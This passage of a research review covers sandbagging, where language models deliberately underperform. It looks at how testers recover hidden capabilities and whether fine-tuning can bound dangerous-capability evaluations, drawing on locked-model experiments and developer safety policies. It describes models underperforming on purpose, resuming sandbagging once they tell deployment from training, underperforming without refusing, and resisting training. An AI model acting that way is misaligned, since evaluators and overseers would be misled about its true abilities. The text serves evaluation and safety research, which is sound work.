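Niyigaba and colleagues also tested ordinary models whose instructions gave them a reason to answer incorrectly. Here the prompt had five examples and fine-tuning had four, so the two methods had nearly equal data. These are accuracy figures in percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test:

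| Model | No elicitation | Prefilled reply | Five examples | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 74.5 |

Both prompts beat fine-tuning on Qwen, but fine-tuning did much better on Mistral and Llama. The examples lowered Mistral's performance, possibly because they made it clearer which answers the model had been instructed to avoid. Models evidently differ in how they respond when examples conflict with an earlier instruction, so a prompt that works on one sandbagging model may fail on another.

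Combining methods helped here too. The researchers compared each model's activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, then removed the attention heads whose activity had become least coordinated with that of related heads. On Llama, this raised the score with five examples from 20.0% to 47.1%. Removing the same number of random heads raised it to only 24.7%.

### Auditors against hidden sandbaggers

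In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models they had locked. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025).

 

One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to work out which ones. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, both came from Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama model on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of cybersecurity exercises.

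For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could not train the models. They relied heavily on prompts, including solved examples and sixteen system prompts, some of which contained irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Prompts improved Cedar's scores less than those of some benign models, and irrelevant text sometimes helped benign models as much as sensible advice. The auditors correctly classified one model out of five.

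The auditors then had 80 person-hours in which they could use fine-tuning. For each test, they took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly, trained on it for many passes and kept the version that scored best. This always raised Cedar's score above what it achieved with the password. The auditors ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's cybersecurity exercises, and finished with two correct classifications out of five. When the researchers tried it on Oak after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

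The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so one demonstration recovered about 270% of that gap. Oak could evidently score higher than it did with the password. The demonstration may have taught the model something about the exercises, or brought out ability that the password didn't. Keeping the best-scoring version would also have inflated the result somewhat.

Benign models also sometimes improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions after a single demonstration. Most models learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the demonstrated moves. A large gain from fine-tuning was therefore weak evidence that a model had been sandbagging, even though the same training reliably removed sandbagging.

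Training on one task improved performance on others in only one of the two sandbagging models, Cedar. After a single demonstration from the science questions, Cedar improved by 17 points on the cybersecurity exercises and 41 points on noughts and crosses. The other model, Oak, barely improved on any task except the one it had trained on. This makes sense because Cedar was underperforming on most of the training tasks, so learning to answer them well meant unlearning the sandbagging. Oak was underperforming only on cybersecurity, so training on other tasks had little sandbagging to correct.

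The auditors also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had unlocked hidden abilities in earlier studies. Refusals almost disappeared, but test scores generally fell. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier studies often used training data much more similar to the tests.

### Editing the activations

Steering failed in Hofstätter and colleagues' experiments, but a different way of editing activations has since matched fine-tuning. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded the residual stream while a model answered about 40 questions, both honestly and while sandbagging. At each layer, they subtracted the average sandbagging vector from the average honest one and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *v* that separates the two states. They then changed each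 vector *h* in the sandbagging model as follows:

new h = h − (h · v) v + t v

The dot product h · v measures how far *h* extends along the direction *v*. The formula replaces that component with *t*, its average value when the model is honest. The rest of *h* stays the same, including most of the information about the question.

In one Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the component averaged −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers moved the component about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Removing the component sets it to 0, which is only 29% of the way. Adding a fixed amount, as ordinary steering does, can also leave it below that threshold.

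The researchers made this edit at five layers in each of eleven password-locked models, using multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered in five of them:

| Model | Component set to honest value | Fine-tuning | Component set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 90 | 25 |
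| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 |

Across all eleven, the edit recovered 94–101% of the gap. In three of Hofstätter and colleagues' own password-locked models, it recovered 94%, 99% and only 44%. For writing code, it recovered 92–105% in three models that specialise in code and 39% in a general-purpose one.

The edit has to be made at the right depth. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain this by proposing that early layers write a signal to underperform and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. If the edit is too early, a later layer writes the signal again, and if it is too late, the answer is already set. Editing a single layer between these points recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

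A tester's main difficulty is getting honest answers to measure. Le and colleagues usually obtained them with the password, which a real tester wouldn't have. Without it, they recovered only about 28% of the gap. A few honest answers can be enough, however. Two pairs of recordings gave 97% recovery in two models, and recordings from school science questions unlocked about 90% of the hidden performance on questions about dangerous knowledge. But the honest answers must come from a model that sandbags in the same way. A direction measured on a model instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model locked by fine-tuning.

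The edit also failed on circuit-broken models, where the signal to underperform returns in layer after layer. On the researchers' own circuit-broken model, the edit's recovery was −11%, while fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On the model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the edit seemed to recover 89% when measured only by the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and actual recovery was 35%.

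Tan and colleagues unlocked circuit-broken models without changing any weights. They ran the model on the password, saved the keys and values it produced at every layer, and inserted them into the attention calculation when the model saw only a question. This restored full performance in all three models tested. The attention equations predict this result, since the question's tokens receive only keys and values from the password. The result also confirms that the weights still contained the ability that fine-tuning had failed to unlock.

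### Why the failure of a prompt proves little

The password for a locked model is a prompt, and it fully restores the hidden abilities. When other prompts fail on such a model, a prompt that works still exists, but the search hasn't found it. Guessing the password is hopeless if it is a random string of even a few tokens.

Gradient descent doesn't necessarily recover a hidden ability either. Le and colleagues trained a soft prompt on their circuit-broken model and recovered at most 2% of the gap. A soft prompt with as many vectors as the password has tokens could in principle have copied the password exactly, so training may well have missed a working solution. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that some abilities can stay hidden despite both prompting and several kinds of further training.

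Most artificial locks are probably easier to open than real sandbagging would be. Researchers usually add them by fine-tuning, which tends to change the model only superficially and leave the hidden ability intact. In a toy task by Greenblatt and colleagues, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to open as locks added by fine-tuning. The models in their main experiments had also practised the strong behaviour, so training may have recovered it more easily than it would recover an ability that no one had trained directly.

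A model that underperforms strategically could also react to the attempt to elicit its abilities. Ryd and colleagues found that their method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. Models that can tell the difference may perform well in training and then sandbag again in deployment. However, Taylor and colleagues note that a model that must reason about when and how to underperform may reveal this in its chain of thought, whereas their locked models had no need to reason about it.

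## Can fine-tuning set an upper bound in a dangerous-capability test?

Someone testing an ordinary model for a dangerous ability has no password that unlocks its best performance. They usually need to know whether the model could reach a threshold, such as 60% on a set of cybersecurity exercises, above which the developer must add safeguards. A fine-tuned score below the threshold rules this out only if fine-tuning brought out the model's full ability, and the score alone can't show that it did.

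### What a score below the threshold proves

A tester can try only some of the methods that fit the budget, so any score they get is a lower bound on the ceiling. A score above the threshold shows that the model can reach it, but a lower score rules that out only if no feasible method does better than the best one tried.

Suppose the threshold is 60%, and the model scores 48% with a good prompt and 52% after fine-tuning. A tester who takes the fine-tuned score as an upper bound will clear the model by eight points. Then a colleague gives the same prompt to the fine-tuned model, and it scores 63%. Both earlier scores were valid lower bounds, but the tester was wrong to treat the fine-tuned score as an upper bound.

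An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked could run both methods separately and keep the successes, without combining them in one system. If one method solves 48 of 100 exercises, the other solves 52, and both solve the same 37, the attacker would solve 48 + 52 − 37 = 63. Testers can check for this with almost no extra work by comparing which exercises each method solves.

Lower bounds are also only approximate. On 100 exercises, a model that succeeds 60% of the time typically scores within about five points of 60%, so a score of 63% is weak evidence that a model has crossed a 60% threshold. The bound is too high if the tester picked the best of many prompts using the same questions that produced the score, or if the model had seen the answers in training.

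### The model's ceiling and an attacker's reach

A model's ceiling is the score it would reach with the best method the budget allows. An attacker may not find that method, and may have less money, skill or access than the tester. A fine-tuned score can therefore be below the model's ceiling but above anything a particular attacker could achieve. For example, a novice who can use the model only through a chat window can't run reinforcement learning on it. A well-funded group that has the weights could repeat the tester's training run and try other methods too.

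Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) make an argument of this kind in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* about o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. They use a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests as an "upper-bound proxy" for what attackers could get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. This is plausible, because a jailbreak mostly works by preventing refusals, and this version has hardly any left to prevent. The bound would fail if the jailbreak also made the model better at the task.

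Once a developer has published a model's weights, an upper bound has to cover the most successful attacker, including anyone who uses methods invented later. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 0.5% chance of finding something the tester missed, the chance of at least one succeeding would be over 99%.

### What safety policies ask testers to do

The tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are meant to approximate what an attacker could extract from the model in a given threat scenario. Testers should use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and keep track of a long task. They should also match the access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI will release its weights. An earlier OpenAI draft (2023) named both fine-tuning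 and tailored prompts as ways to bring out abilities.

OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find a method that overcomes it or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would score without sandbagging. The framework doesn't explain how to calculate that bound. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

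OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and publicly summarizes the safety framework it maintains under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It repeats that elicitation gives a lower bound and adds that decisions should include safety margins, without giving their size. It also notes that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold. A lower bound alone can't show this, so the margin has to cover any capability the tests missed.

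OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached its highest threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September, after further tests, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for firm proof, it would have treated Astra as less capable than it was for more than three weeks.

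Anthropic's rules for elicitation used to be more specific. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes an early method that used 1% of compute for elicitation and kept a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced these numbers with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, saying that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. The current version, from July 2026, has no specific requirement for elicitation or fine-tuning. Instead, Anthropic commits to publishing regular reports with its evidence and reasoning about risk.

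The numerical rules did not prevent simple omissions. In its 2024 review, included in the policy's online history, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. The company thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability. But these techniques are among the easiest to use, and a large fine-tuning budget would not have made up for leaving them out.

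METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has written sample policies for developers. One requires state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating a model (METR, 2025). An August draft links to the safety chapter of the EU code and includes standards for the evaluation team's qualifications and resources (METR, 2025). A template for developers of less advanced models suggests using chain of thought, taking the most common of several answers, and trying more than one scaffold. Its thresholds are conservative because simple benchmarks measure risky abilities only roughly.

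Taylor and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, make the clearest recommendation to fine-tune. They advise developers to remove possible sandbagging by training models on correct examples of the task being tested. They present this as a short-term measure and call for more research on whether it works reliably.

| Source | Fine-tuning | Prompts and tools | Status of the score |
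|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | If the weights will be released | Best available scaffolds, highest settings, almost no refusals | Lower bound |
| OpenAI, 2026 framework | No specific rule | No specific rule | Lower bound, with safety margins |
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | No specific rule | No specific rule | No stated bound |
| Taylor and colleagues | Recommended against sandbagging | Unreliable against sandbagging | No guarantee |

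None of these treats a fine-tuned score as a proven upper bound.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues provide a detailed public example of fine-tuning a model to find out how dangerous it could become. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they trained a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

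The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model's score on a general science test stayed about the same. For biology, they taught it to use a web browser and trained it on a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition exercises and tested it on held-out professional-level ones.

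Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's scores on many biology tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On one set of free-response questions, the released model scored 0% because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat human experts, who scored about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four outside tests, the two models were about equal on average.

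Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional exercises rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. On the hardest tests, which simulate an attack on a whole network, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with its "field-leading training stack", and that the company's internal safety group concluded the model still had not reached the "High" level in either area. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at that level.

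These results are good evidence about what a skilled attacker could have done in 2025, but they don't establish an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data were limited and uneven, and their scaffolds were basic. Further pretraining might also have added knowledge, such as from the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out.

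The comparison with o3 doesn't establish an upper bound either. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 on most tests. But that judgement also depended on elicitation, so it has the same weakness. The comparison is more useful for estimating how much the release would add to the abilities already available. To estimate this, the researchers also compared their fine-tuned model with other open models that they had not fine-tuned in the same way. This probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, so their conclusion that its release added little risk was cautious.

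### Why testers rely on fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is still the best single method for many dangerous-capability tests. It has recovered hidden capabilities from locked models more reliably than prompting has, and it can almost eliminate refusals. Refusals can make a score meaningless, as the rise from 0% to above the expert level shows.

Fine-tuning also reflects a real threat. Attackers can modify open weights however they like, and the developer can't take the weights back. The same applies to a closed model if someone steals its weights. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry list theft and unauthorised modification as routes to catastrophic misuse. A prompt-only test doesn't cover an attacker who can fine-tune the model, however good the prompts are.

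One reason to give testers access to the weights is that they can change the weights and still use any prompt. That doesn't justify relying on a fine-tuned score alone, because the score reflects one training run, usually with one way of prompting the trained model.

Finally, fine-tuning can overestimate what an attacker could get from a model. Training may teach the model things it didn't know, and the tester may have better data than most attackers. Wallace and colleagues point out that some of their biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. Their fine-tuned scores may therefore be too high for many attackers, which is safer than being too low.

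### Where the premise can fail

The premise that no feasible method does better than fine-tuning is doubtful on tasks where fine-tuning is known to have trouble. For example, a model trained on "A is B" may fail to infer that B is A, and fine-tuning may cause a model to stop writing out its reasoning. A fine-tuning run can also fail because of a bad learning rate or too few examples.

When an attack is beyond current experts, the tester may have no demonstrations to train the model on. If the model also scores 0%, as on the simulated network attacks, reinforcement learning that rewards only complete successes teaches it nothing. The tester then has to train it on easier exercises, as Wallace and colleagues did, and hope that the ability transfers.

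Changes outside a model's weights may also make up for what it lacks more easily than fine-tuning does. Most of the failures they saw in cybersecurity had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. They cite earlier studies in which scaffolds that track progress and delegate parts of a task improved performance. An attacker might therefore gain more from a better scaffold than from training the model on further exercises.

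Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model not to refuse explicitly could lead it to underperform without refusing. A tester who saw the refusal rate fall to zero might then wrongly conclude that the model was performing as well as it could. Work on exploration hacking suggests that a model might also deliberately resist training if it detects that it is being trained.

### Checking whether anything does better

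Testers can't try every method, but they can look for evidence that the premise is false. The most direct check is to keep eliciting after fine-tuning, by giving the fine-tuned model good prompts, solved examples, room to reason, better tools and several attempts. In the invented example, this would have revealed the 63% score. Testers should also run the same prompts on the original model, since fine-tuning may have made the model worse at using prompts.

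Wallace and colleagues did some of this. In cybersecurity, they tried supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold in which the model chose between several possible next steps, and neither added more than four points. In biology, taking the most common of several answers did not help. These extra attempts make their result more convincing than a single training run would. They didn't report an automated search for better prompts, which might have avoided some of the problems with time limits and tools.

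Another check is to plot the score against the effort spent. Suppose these are the scores as a tester repeatedly doubles the amount of training:

| Training effort | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 45% |
| 2× | 44% | 51% |
| 4× | 48% | 52% |
| 8× | 52% | 52% |

Both models finish at 52%. Model A is still gaining four points with each doubling, and at that rate it would reach 60% with 32× the effort, so its final score is a poor guide to what an attacker with more resources could do. Model B has levelled off, so more of the same training probably won't help, though a different method might, as prompt search did in Tiwari and colleagues' network task.

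Such a curve can also show how many more attempts it would take to close the remaining gap. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. They think a well-funded group working in private could make that many attempts, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Whether an attacker could reach 75% therefore depends on the kind of attack as well as the attacker's resources.

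Testers can also train on a few correct solutions from the task itself, as Taylor and colleagues recommend, and test on different questions. A large jump in score after one or a few demonstrations suggests that earlier methods had missed some of the model's capability. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a stronger OpenAI model and saw no improvement. But those solutions were to school-level and uncategorised exercises, while the test used professional ones, so they didn't quite demonstrate the task being tested. For the most dangerous tasks, producing a correct demonstration may also be unsafe.

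### Positive controls

In a laboratory, a positive control is a sample that should give a positive result, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. A password-locked model can serve as a positive control for elicitation. One team locks an ability behind a password in a copy of the model, and another team tries to recover it without the password. If the second team fails, a low score from the same methods on the real model is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

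The rules of Taylor and colleagues' auditing game are a useful guide to building such controls. On at least one task, the password had to raise the score by at least ten points, and the increase had to be statistically significant on 100 samples. The password could not contain information about how to solve the task, because then a higher score would not show that the model already had the ability. The game also included models with nothing hidden, whose scores could be no more than five points below the original model's. The testers needed these models to learn how often their methods raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

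Controls with a known ceiling also allow testers to estimate how much they have missed. If a method recovers a share *r* of the gap in the controls, and the same share in the real model, then:

estimated ceiling = plain score + (elicited score − plain score) / r

Suppose a model scores 20% with a plain prompt and 54% after elicitation, and the elicitation method recovered 85% of the gap in the controls. The estimated ceiling is 20 + 34 / 0.85 = 60%. A tester with a threshold of 58% would have cleared the model on its elicited score, but the estimated ceiling is above it.

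The estimate depends heavily on *r*:

| Share of the gap recovered | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 95% | 56% |
| 85% | 60% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 44% | 97% |

The last row is realistic, since Le and colleagues' activation edit did no better than that on one locked model. The average recovery rate gives a best guess at the ceiling, but a safety margin should be based on a rate near the bottom of the plausible range. In this example, lowering the rate from 85% to 70% raises the margin above the elicited score from 6 points to nearly 15.

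The formula doesn't work when elicitation fails completely. If the elicited score is also 20%, the estimated ceiling is 20% whatever *r* is, even if the model is hiding a great deal. Dividing by an average recovery rate corrects only for partial success. Testers also need to know how often a method fails completely, and a few controls aren't enough to establish that. If a method worked on ten controls out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Taylor and colleagues had ten models in total and declined to give any statistical guarantee.

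Even a large set of controls may not resemble the real model, because artificial locks are probably easier to remove than real sandbagging. The known ceiling can also be too low, as it was for Oak. Testers can reduce these problems by using several kinds of lock, including some built in from the start of training, and by hiding abilities similar to those they are worried about. But they still have to assume that the recovery rate carries over to the real model.

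### Cost and access

A thorough test is expensive. Wallace and colleagues assumed a computing budget of millions of dollars, and experts also had to collect the data. Anthropic's original 1% rule would have meant spending the equivalent of $1 million on elicitation for a training run that used $100 million of compute. Prompt searches, repeated runs and controls would add to the cost.

Evaluators also have limited time, because developers release models often. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses automated tests for every model it covers and reserves slower, more intensive studies for cases that need them. This saves effort, but if the automated tests elicit a model's capabilities weakly, the model could score too low to ever reach the intensive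 stage.

With a wide safety margin, developers will sometimes add safeguards to models that don't need them, and safeguards can be expensive. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But narrowing the margin to save money doesn't make the estimated upper bound on a model's capability any more certain.

Fine-tuning may also create the ability it is supposed to reveal. For an open-weight release, this hardly affects the conclusion, because an attacker could do the same training. For a closed model, it can make the tester overestimate what users could get from the model as it stands. Testers can check for this by giving the same training to a similar model that is known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the ability instead of bringing it out. The amount of information the tested model absorbs during training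 is another clue.

The trained model can itself be dangerous. OpenAI did not release the weights of its worst-case versions and described the training only in general terms. A developer that strengthens a model's harmful abilities has to protect the result at least as carefully as the original. In some cases, it may be better to stop once the model has crossed the threshold than to measure how far past it the model can go.

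Outside testers usually can't fine-tune a closed model freely. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers to read its risk reports with few or no redactions, but this doesn't give them the weights. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce that includes a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A similar arrangement for capability tests could let outsiders run their own training without removing the weights from the developer's premises.

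Until outsiders have such access, they can prove that a model is dangerous by finding a prompt that takes it over the threshold. They would find it much harder to show that the model is safe, because failing to find such a prompt reveals little about what someone with the weights could do.
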